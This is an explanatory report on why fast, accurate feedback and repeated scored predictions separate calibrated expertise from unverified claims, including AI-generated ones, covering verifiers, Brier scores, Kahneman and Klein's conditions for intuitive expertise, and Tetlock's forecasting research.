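# Feedback and retries: what separates expert prediction from unverified AI-generated claims

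## What do feedback, retries and verification mean here?

People and organisations act every day on predictions they cannot yet check. Some come from sources with a long record of earlier predictions that somebody compared with events, while others, including many of the reports, proofs and forecasts that AI systems now write on request, come from sources with no such record. Psychologists, statisticians and AI researchers have each asked what distinguishes the two, largely in separate literatures and using different terms for the same things.

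Take two claims. A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. An AI system, in an assessment of a new housing policy, writes that the policy will succeed by 2045. The AI system may well be right, and tomorrow may well stay dry. Yet most people would plan a picnic around the forecast, and few would stake a city's budget on the assessment. The thesis under examination is an account of why that attitude is reasonable. In its simplest form: **fast, trustworthy feedback and a large supply of retries make the difference between calibrated skill and mere assertion.**

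The thesis conflates a claim about how people and machines become good at predicting, which is by repeatedly finding out how their predictions turned out, with a claim about how anyone else can tell that they are good. Someone can gain the skill without giving others a way to verify it. A doctor, for example, might learn a great deal from thirty years of patients but leave no record that would let an outsider distinguish her from a confident colleague who learned nothing.

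Nobody has checked the rain forecast either when the forecaster makes it. It is credible because thousands of earlier forecasts have been compared with the weather that followed. When a computer has checked a mathematical proof line by line, the check applies to the proof itself, so it hardly matters who or what produced it or how often that source had been wrong before. The 2045 claim has neither kind of support. Nobody can check it today, and no AI system of the present kind has existed long enough to have a record of twenty-year forecasts.

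### Feedback

The *ground truth* is the fact that settles whether a prediction or claim was right, such as an election result or a rain gauge's reading. *Feedback* is information about how an earlier answer compared with the ground truth. Feedback can be late, inaccurate or incomplete, and any one of these problems can impair learning.

Delay is the easiest to see. The rain forecaster waits a day for each result, and so can complete some ten thousand rounds of forecast and result in a career. Someone who forecasts twenty years ahead gets one round, perhaps two. Making a hundred such forecasts at once doesn't help much, because the results all arrive together, too late to improve any of the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasts about threats to humanity's survival as a domain of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies",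 meaning that the result comes late and nothing measurable in the meantime stands in for it very well.

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. His technique included feeling patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out did go on to develop typhoid, because he was carrying the infection from one to the next on his hands. Every one of his many cases confirmed his judgement, but he had no feedback on whether the patients had typhoid before he examined them.

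Hogarth and colleagues illustrate incomplete feedback with a personnel manager who hires people based on a test. The manager sees how high scorers perform in the job but never sees how low scorers would have performed, because they work elsewhere. If the rejected candidates would have done just as well, the test is worthless, but the manager can't learn this from observing the people hired, even if each observation is accurate. Hiring more people by the same rule won't provide the missing information.

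Robin Hogarth calls good conditions for learning *kind* learning environments and bad ones *wicked*. *Decisions from experience* (Frey, 2020) quotes a definition from Hogarth and Soyer in which people in a kind environment receive "accurate and complete feedback". *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) repeats Hogarth's example of someone well placed to learn, a meteorologist, whose feedback is both timely and accurate.

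Even ideal feedback teaches only about the situations it came from. If the local university lowers its admission standards and the manager doesn't notice, the lessons of past hires no longer fit the present applicants, however sound they were. The same goes for borrowed authority: a superb record on tomorrow's rain lends very little to a claim about housing in 2045. (Feedback is also no use where there is nothing to learn, which is why Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, require a predictable environment as well as the opportunity to learn it.)

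### Three meanings of "retry"

The word "retry" is where arguments about this thesis most often go astray, because it covers three different things.

A *scored repetition* is one of many different predictions, each made once and later scored. The rain forecaster makes 365 of them a year. They build her skill and reveal it, but they don't let her try the same question again after it has been scored. If she gave a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday and Tuesday was dry, she can't forecast that Tuesday again. She may revise her forecast on Monday evening as new data come in, but that isn't a retry, because nobody has told her that her first answer was wrong.

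*Repeated attempts at one problem* let an AI system try again after failing. When searching for a proof, it can write a candidate, submit it to a program that checks each step, learn that step 14 fails, and write another. Its *retry budget* is the number of times it may do this before it must hand in an answer. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is right, but this helps only if there is a *verifier*, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a human referee, or another AI model. Without a verifier, a thousand candidate proofs may include a correct one, but there is no way to tell which it is.

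In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Packing them is hard, but checking that a proposed packing fits and measuring the outer hexagon are easy. Wei points out that such a system may, in a sense, overfit to its one problem. That would be a flaw in ordinary machine learning, where the goal is to do well on problems the system hasn't seen, but it's harmless here because the goal is to solve only that one problem.

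*Selection among tries* means reporting the best of many attempts, entrants or methods after seeing the results. Hogarth and colleagues mention companies that drop their badly performing mutual funds. An investor who looks at the remaining funds sees flattering past returns and will expect too much of the future. The company tried many funds, each only once, and the investor saw the ones that did well.

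Selection among tries looks a lot like repeated attempts with a verifier, because in both a winner is picked from many attempts. They differ in what it takes to win. A sound proof checker accepts only correct proofs, so a proof that passes is correct however many attempts failed before it. But a fund can beat the market for five years by luck, and the more funds a company starts, the more of them will do so. To judge a winning fund, one therefore needs to know how many others failed.

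The rain forecaster has many scored repetitions but no repeated attempts at the same forecast. The AI system looking for a proof may make thousands of attempts at one theorem that nobody will ever need to prove again. Both have "lots of retries", but that description leaves out how they differ. The forecaster's record supports trust in her next forecast, while the system's attempts support trust only in one finished proof, which the verifier has checked.

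An AI system can also have scored repetitions during training, when its developers adjust it according to how well it did on a great many problems. Wei's "verifier's law" is a version of the thesis for AI training: the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He asks for checks that rest on an objective truth, take seconds, run on many solutions at once, track quality with little noise, and can rank solutions as better or worse. Speed and low noise correspond to the delay and accuracy of feedback. Running many checks at once has no real counterpart in a human career.

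### Unverified, hard to verify, unfalsifiable

An *unverified claim* is one that no adequate verifier has yet checked. It may be true or false, and it may or may not be possible to find out which. For example, an AI-written proof that nothing has checked is unverified, even though a proof checker might settle it within a few hours.

Other claims are unverified because checking them is slow or expensive. Wei's example is the claim that eating only bison and broccoli is good for people in general, which anyone can make but which would take years to check. The problem gets worse when claims can be produced quickly. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus observes that AI can now generate a whole paper in minutes, including figures and citations, while each submission still takes a reviewer hours. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Where people break that rule,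 many claims will go unchecked even though each could have been checked on its own.

An *unfalsifiable claim* is one that no possible observation would count against. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished scientific theories from others by whether they could be refuted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a theory that survives its tests is corroborated but never verified, because a universal law covers more cases than anyone has observed. That restriction applies to universal laws, whereas a person can check a prediction such as "it will rain here on Tuesday" when Tuesday comes.

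As worded, the 2045 claim is close to unfalsifiable because "succeed" is vague. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting competitions, and his colleagues describe this problem in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). A prediction that something "might happen", all else equal, can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and all else is never equal. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that it almost did or that it still will, and a defender of the housing policy could say either in 2045.

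Better wording would fix much of this. The guidelines *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommend Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant who looked into the future could give the question a definite answer. She could answer "Will the median rent in this city, as the statistics office reports it for 2045, be below 30% of median income?" but not "Will the US decline as a world power?"

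A forecast with a date and a number can still be hard to verify. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be regularly selling a cultured-meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear who had won because the wording didn't specify what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

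The rewritten housing claim is now falsifiable but still hard to verify. Its author can quickly fix the vague wording but must still wait nineteen years to see whether the claim is right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Tomorrow's weather alone can't show whether the rain forecast was wrong. The forecaster gave dry weather a 30% chance, so neither a dry day nor a wet one would contradict her. Probabilities like hers can only be checked against the outcomes of many forecasts.

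One way to do this is to collect all the days on which she said 70% and count how many were wet. If about 70% were, and her 20% and 90% days match in the same way, she has good *calibration*, meaning that her stated probabilities agree with the frequencies. Judging calibration takes many scored repetitions. Over ten 70% days, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get five wet ones, or nine. Over a thousand, if the days are independent, the number of wet ones will usually be within about 30 of 700.

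The other way is to give each forecast a penalty and take the average. Glenn Brier (1950) proposed one such penalty in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. (Meteorologists use "verification" for scoring forecasts in bulk; elsewhere in this report it means checking a particular answer.) The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. A forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average penalty over all questions, so lower is better. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

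Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about forecasters who played the system. If the scoring method rewards something other than honest opinion, a forecaster has reason to study the method instead of the weather. His score removes that temptation. If the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, her average cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

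The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the event is, and her report can't change it. The second is a penalty for reporting anything other than *p*. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while a report of 1.0 gives 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if the forecaster's true belief is the only report with the best expected score, as it is here.

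It would be easy to think that any sensible-looking penalty does this. Leave out the squaring, and charge the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and the incentive turns around:

| Reported probability (true chance 0.7) | Average cost, squared difference | Average cost, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

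If forecasts are scored by the plain difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 70% scores best by claiming certainty. Brier wrote that, under his rule, a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. In Brier's worked example, it rains on three of ten occasions. Someone who knew only that proportion would do best to say 0.3 every time, which is perfectly calibrated and gets a score of 0.21, where lower is better. (Brier's own figure is 0.42 because he adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".) A forecaster in the same climate who says 0.9 on a quarter of days and 0.1 on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.09. Her forecasts are more concentrated, a property Gneiting and Raftery call *sharpness*.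 They hold that a forecaster should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows.

A low score can also come from easy questions. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain every day averages a score of about 0.01. Even an excellent forecaster in a changeable climate might never score that low. Gneiting and Raftery treat forecasters' scores as directly comparable only when the forecasts cover exactly the same situations.

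## When does experience make an expert's predictions accurate?

A Brier score measures how accurate a forecaster is, but not how she became accurate. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether practice makes people better at prediction. Some studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were remarkably good. Others kept finding experienced professionals who predicted no better than students, and often worse than a simple formula.

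Gary Klein comes from the first camp, which calls its work *naturalistic decision making* and watches experts on the job. Daniel Kahneman came from the second, which studies mental shortcuts, or *heuristics*, and the errors they cause, mostly in the laboratory. They spent several years trying to work out where they differed, found to their surprise that they agreed about most things, and published the result in 2009 with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree".

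### Fire crews, nurses and formulas

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews make good decisions with no time to compare options. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed that they would narrow the choice to two. A commander recognised the kind of fire in front of him, thought of an action that suited it, and ran through it in his head. If the action seemed to work, he gave the order. If it didn't, he adjusted it or went on to the next most plausible action.

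Collins, in *Expertise*, quotes Klein's story of a lieutenant whose crew was hosing a kitchen fire that didn't respond as it should have. The lieutenant felt uneasy but couldn't say why, and he ordered everyone out shortly before the floor they had been standing on collapsed.

Some nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had noticed. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a training course.

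Kahneman's camp traces its scepticism to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes ranging from success at college to reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, and found that human judges often matched the formulas but rarely beat them. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the judges did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

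In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found much of the reason why a formula can beat an expert who knows more than the formula contains. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements rather than to the patients' actual diagnoses. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein see human inconsistency as the only plausible explanation. A clinician who sees the same file twice may well give two different answers, while her equation gives the same answer each time.

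The two camps also measure expertise differently. Klein's usually relies on colleagues' opinions, such as other firefighters saying that a fire wouldn't have spread so far if a particular commander had been there. Meehl's compares the expert with the best available formula. A nurse could be far better than a beginner and still predict less accurately than a formula, so the findings don't contradict each other. But relying on colleagues' opinions makes the evidence for the fire commanders' expertise weaker than it looks. Nobody has a Brier score for the lieutenant's predictions, and books are unlikely to include false alarms, such as a lieutenant evacuating a building that doesn't collapse.

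### Two conditions

Kahneman and Klein use Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back an answer stored in memory. If that is right, intuition deserves trust only if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that the environment has *validity*, meaning stable relationships between cues that someone could identify and later events. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives some sign of it. A share that is about to rise probably doesn't, because if public information predicted the rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Validity doesn't require certainty. Poker is a high-validity environment because good play reliably improves a player's chances, even though good players lose many hands.

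The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Psychologists who follow Egon Brunswik, an early student of how people use uncertain cues, have a formula that shows how the conditions interact. In its simplest form it is

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighting of the available cues predicts the outcome, *G* measures how closely the person's own weighting matches the best one, and *R*ₛ measures how consistently she applies it. (The full version has another term for knowledge that a simple weighting misses.)

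Suppose that *R*ₑ is 0.6 and that a clinician weighs the cues nearly correctly (*G* = 0.9) but not very consistently (*R*ₛ = 0.7). Her judgements will correlate with the outcomes at about 0.38. Replacing her with an equation, as Goldberg did, raises *R*ₛ to 1 and the correlation to 0.54. If she then learned the ideal weights, the correlation would reach 0.6, and further practice could not raise it. Feedback can improve *G* and perhaps *R*ₛ, but not *R*ₑ, which depends on how well the cues predict the outcomes. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that nobody can master predicting a fair coin, because there is nothing to learn.

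A stock picker gets fast, accurate, numerical feedback every trading day, but by Kahneman and Klein's account, it can't make her good at picking stocks. This limits the thesis that feedback and retries are what separate expert prediction from unverified AI-generated claims.

Even if an investor can't foresee the market, experience could still make her calibrated by teaching her to give suitably wide ranges. But people often make their ranges too narrow. Moore, who worked with Philip Tetlock on a forecasting project, describes research in which people gave ranges for the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The ranges should have contained the right answer about 80% of the time, but they did so less than a third of the time. Low validity can't explain that failure, because people could have given wider ranges without getting any better at predicting the market.

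The two conditions don't guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but paid too much attention to how a player looked.

### Good at one task, poor at the next

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted occupations by whether researchers had found real expertise in them. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts were among those who did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

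Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail.

An expert can predict accurately in one task and fail in another that looks nearly identical, even when using the same knowledge. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst. A company's value is fairly predictable, since earnings and the going price-to-earnings ratio account for most of it. Predicting whether the share price will *change* is close to impossible, because the price already reflects what other competent analysts know.

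The analyst may not notice where her skill ends, and her clients are even less likely to. Kahneman suspects that some professionals are overconfident because they get good feedback on their short-term judgements, become justifiably confident in them, and carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

### Why confidence is a poor guide

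As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and an interview. He came away from each assessment feeling strongly that he knew the candidate and how he would do in training and eventually in combat. The officer school's statistics on how the candidates had actually done showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as confident about each candidate. He later named this the *illusion of validity*.

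The case is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the thesis. He received accurate feedback on his own predictions and understood what it implied about his judgements, but they felt the same to him as before. Perhaps that is because the statistics described candidates as a group, whereas he met them one at a time.

Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell by feel whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude shortcut. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak evidence can be very consistent. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes an example, a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp. Oskamp gave 32 people (8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates) a case study of a troubled young man, in four parts. After each part they answered the same five-option multiple-choice questions about him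 and estimated their chances of being right. After the first part they got 26% right, barely above chance, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read on, their confidence rose but their accuracy hardly changed. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident, and the psychologists had done no better than the students.

In a 1959 experiment, Goldberg showed experienced clinicians, trainees and secretaries test results from 30 patients, half of whom had brain damage, and asked them to identify which ones did. All three groups got 65 to 70% right, and people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

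Overconfidence also stops people from using help. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants judged from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look at the answers of an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom looked and were less accurate than the equation.

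Klein's experts, such as engineers and weather forecasters, seem to know the limits of their expertise. They tend to refuse questions outside their field and to name someone better placed to answer. Klein and Kahneman link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. If they're right, people learn from good feedback where their competence ends as well as how to do the job. But their evidence is observational, and cautious people may be more likely to choose fields like engineering.

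### When the decision hides the outcome

Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments concerns the second condition, the opportunity to learn. People can still learn badly in a field with plenty of valid cues. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes Hogarth's example of doctors in a hospital emergency room. Their patients go home to a family doctor or upstairs to another ward, and the emergency room doctors rarely find out what happened to them. The hospital could make this environment kinder simply by forwarding the outcomes to the emergency room. Commoncog extends the point to investing, where people can write down their reasons when they make a decision and review them later. This may well help investors separate luck from skill, but it can't supply valid cues where there aren't any.

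Often the decision itself removes the feedback. Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth described this in 1978, using the manager who learns only about the people he hires. Numbers show how bad the problem is. Suppose that an employer interviews 1,000 applicants and hires the 200 with the best ratings. A year later 160 of the 200 are doing well, and she concludes that her interviews work. Whether they do depends on the 800 people she turned away:

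| Share of rejected applicants who would have done well | What the employer sees | Success rate if she had hired at random | Her interviews are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 of 200 do well | 56% | useful |
| 80% | 160 of 200 do well | 80% | worthless |
| 90% | 160 of 200 do well | 88% | harmful |

Her experience is identical in every row. After ten years she will have 1,600 successes to point to and much more confidence. Comparing her best-rated hires with her worst-rated ones won't tell her much, because all of them did well in the interview. To find out which row she is in, she would have to hire some people she expects to fail, which few employers would pay for. If she hired 50 of the rejected applicants at random, about 25 would do well in the first row, 40 in the second and 45 in the third.

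Shopkeepers have a milder version of the problem. A shop that orders 100 coats and sells 70 knows that demand was 70. If it sells all 100, it can't tell whether demand was 101 or 300. Larrick and Feiler report an experiment they ran with Jordan Tong, in which people had to learn about demand from sales like these. The participants came to underestimate demand, even with training in supply chain management and rewards for accuracy.

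A novice can also learn from the results of other people's attempts. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody has to learn by personal experience which mushrooms are poisonous, and that medical students start from thousands of past studies. But a profession can also pass on mistakes. Despite centuries of experience with bloodletting, doctors kept teaching that it worked.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

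The best-known evidence that feedback produces calibration is a comparison of two professions. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its public rain forecasts since 1965, so their calibration is easy to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described results from such forecasts and from experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable (meteorologists' term for calibrated) probabilities for both rain and temperature. According to Larrick and Feiler, when forecasters said 90%, it rained 90% of the time.

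Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (1981) did the same for physicians who estimated the probability that a patient had pneumonia. Plous plots the physicians' results beside Murphy and Winkler's later data on weather forecasters. The forecasters' points lie almost exactly on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration. Most of the physicians' points lie well below it, because pneumonia was less common than they had estimated.

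More recent work suggests the problem persists. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports a study in which practitioners read short patient descriptions and estimated the chance of disease. Attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive chest X-ray, while the scientific evidence supported 46 to 65%. After a negative X-ray, they put it at 50%, while the evidence supported 10 to 19%.

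Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, while doctors often don't learn whether they were right. This difference in feedback is the usual explanation for the contrast, but the two professions also differ in several other ways.

Pneumonia is much rarer among coughing patients than rain is in most places. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* describes research on 2,810 patients with a cough in 12 European countries, of whom 140, or 5%, had pneumonia. A rate that low is easy to overestimate. Doctors may also estimate high partly out of caution, because a patient may die if they miss a case, while a forecaster scored by Brier's rule has no reason to exaggerate.

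Forecasters also have practice at the task the researchers measured, which is stating probabilities. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* notes that early in the twentieth century US forecasters only said whether it would rain, and that stating a probability later became part of the job. Few doctors have to put a percentage on a diagnosis. Forecasters get help too, from computed "guidance" forecasts that they consult before giving their own. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments in Weather Service offices, one of which examined the effect of that guidance.

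The environment can vary even within one profession. Tape and colleagues studied physicians' pneumonia judgements in three American states. Their study, cited by the Brunswik Society (2022), showed that researchers need to examine how predictable the illness is before they judge the physicians.

The European study shows the feedback more clearly because every patient had an X-ray, whatever the doctor thought. The doctors correctly diagnosed pneumonia in about 41 of the 140 patients who had it (29%), missed about 99, and wrongly diagnosed it in 31 others. A little more than half of their pneumonia diagnoses were therefore right. In ordinary practice, a doctor who doesn't diagnose pneumonia may not order an X-ray, so the doctors would not have learned of many of those 99 mistakes. They diagnosed pneumonia too rarely, which complicates the idea that doctors always see too much disease, although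 a yes-or-no diagnosis isn't the same as a stated probability.

*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, an analysis of the Weather Service's rain forecasts, found them relatively well calibrated and skilful but somewhat lacking in accuracy and in discrimination, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, found that human forecasters improved on the raw output of computer models. This makes weather forecasters the best counterexample to the view that experts should leave prediction to formulas. Where cues are valid and results arrive daily, a person who starts from the formula's answer can apparently improve on it.

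### What feedback changed in experiments

Because professions differ in so many ways, a cleaner test of feedback is to give it to similar people. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgements each, with detailed feedback on their calibration. Their calibration improved surprisingly quickly, with nearly all the gain coming after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. But the training carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

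The speed suggests that becoming calibrated and acquiring knowledge are different kinds of learning. Chess masters need about ten years to build up their store of patterns, but an overconfident person can become calibrated in an afternoon by saying 70% where she used to say 90%, without learning anything new about the subject. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results only partly fit that comparison, because most of the gain came in one session and some of it didn't carry over beyond the training tasks.

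In 1987, Hal Arkes and colleagues eliminated overconfidence with even less feedback, on just five problems that were harder than they looked. Sieck (2007) notes that this result gives some support to a rival explanation of overconfidence, in which the questions are unduly tricky and the people answering them are not biased. Perhaps the feedback simply taught people that this test was tricky, which would be a sensible lesson, but about the test rather than their own judgment.

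Expecting feedback may be enough to reduce overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler cite research by Armor and Sackett, who found that people hold inflated views of their own performance when no feedback is coming, and more modest views when they expect an immediate and accurate result.

The experiment that most damages a strong version of the thesis used no feedback. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. In one condition, participants had to write down reasons for and against each answer before choosing. According to Plous, this made them extremely well calibrated, roughly as well as people who had gone through intensive feedback. It also made them slightly more accurate. A follow-up showed that only reasons against the preferred answer helped. Plous allows that some participants may have taken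 the instructions as a hint to sound less sure, but other researchers have since confirmed the effect.

Prompt feedback can also fail completely. Collins describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 business students tried 20 times to buy a company. In the usual version of this puzzle, the company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, every value is equally likely, and only the owner knows the figure. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any bid that equals or exceeds what the company is worth to him.

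The best bid is $0, because any higher bid loses money on average, even one that looks reasonable, such as $60. If the owner accepts $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to him, or $30 on average. It is therefore worth $45 on average to the buyer, who loses an average of $15. The students saw the result of each bid immediately and watched their money shrink, but only 5 of the 72 worked out that they should bid nothing.

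Collins takes this as a case in which the conditions for expertise held and expertise still didn't develop. But the conditions don't seem to have fully held. The feedback was fast but ambiguous, because one accepted bid in three makes a profit, so wrong bids sometimes made money by luck. Participants also had only 20 rounds to learn from.

### Tetlock's political experts

Kahneman and Klein are most pessimistic about political forecasting. They rely on Tetlock's roughly twenty-year study, published as a book in 2005, of experts who made long-term forecasts of political and economic events. The experts had excellent educations and long experience, but in Kahneman and Klein's summary, their long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Larrick and Feiler rate political pundits slightly higher, calling them "only marginally better than novices".

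Kahneman and Klein conclude that the environment is at fault and that the task is "simply impossible". In a thought experiment, they imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would then have gone very differently, and no expert could have foreseen it.

The thought experiment shows that some of history depends on accidents, but not that all of it does, and these experts' failure doesn't establish that nobody could succeed. The experts lacked the second condition and perhaps the first too. A political forecaster may wait years for a result and then argue about what it meant, so she would have little chance to learn valid cues even if they existed. Tetlock's study can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires asking many people questions with short deadlines and clear answers, and scoring their forecasts, which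 Tetlock did next.

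## How can a forecaster prove skill with one try per question?

On 1 September 2011, the volunteers in Tetlock's new project were asked to estimate the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such incidents happen in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that trained forecasters working in teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

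If an event happens after a trained forecaster gave it a 20% chance, that doesn't show that the training backfired, since a 20% forecast allows for the event to happen one time in five. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 80% and another, who knows nothing about it, gives it 50%. If the event happens, her probability for it was only 1.6 times his (0.8 ÷ 0.5), which is weak evidence that she knew more. Scoring repeated forecasts can give much stronger evidence. If 16 out of 20 such events happen, the results as a whole are about 47 times as likely under her forecasts as under his.

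### What a good score is made of

A Brier score mixes a forecaster's ability with the difficulty of the questions. Mellers and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. It groups together all the forecasts that state the same probability and compares each group with what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ is the number in group *k*, *f*ₖ is the probability forecast in that group, *o*ₖ is the share of that group's events that happened, and *o* is the share of all events that happened.

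The first term penalizes poor calibration. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It has a minus sign because higher resolution improves (lowers) the score. The last term is the base uncertainty of the questions, which the forecaster can't affect.

Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen. Ana says 40% every time. Ben says 70% for 50 events, 35 of which happen, and 10% for the other 50, 5 of which happen. Carl gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that he says 90% where Ben says 70%.

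| | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Carl | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help anyone decide what to prepare for. Carl is overconfident, but his forecasts are still much more useful than Ana's.

### How many questions are enough?

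Beating someone who knows nothing is easy. It takes far longer to show that one competent forecaster is better than another.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster says 50%, and her rival says 60%. Her penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. His is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so he either beats her by 0.09 or loses to her by 0.11. Her edge averages 0.01 per question, but its standard deviation is 0.10.

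*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a general version of this. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores over *N* questions is at most δ/√*N*. Halving this limit on the effect of luck therefore takes four times as many questions.

By the usual 95% standard, an edge counts as real if it is at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. For an edge of 0.01, that requires

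*N* = (1.96 × 0.10 / 0.01)² ≈ 385 questions.

Even then, a forecaster whose true edge is 0.01 has only about an even chance of passing the test, because her luck is as likely to be bad as good. Giving her an 80% chance means replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the number of questions to about 785. A bigger edge takes far fewer questions to detect. If the rival is off by 20 percentage points instead of 10, the edge is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so about 100 questions give her an even chance of passing and about 200 give her an 80% chance.

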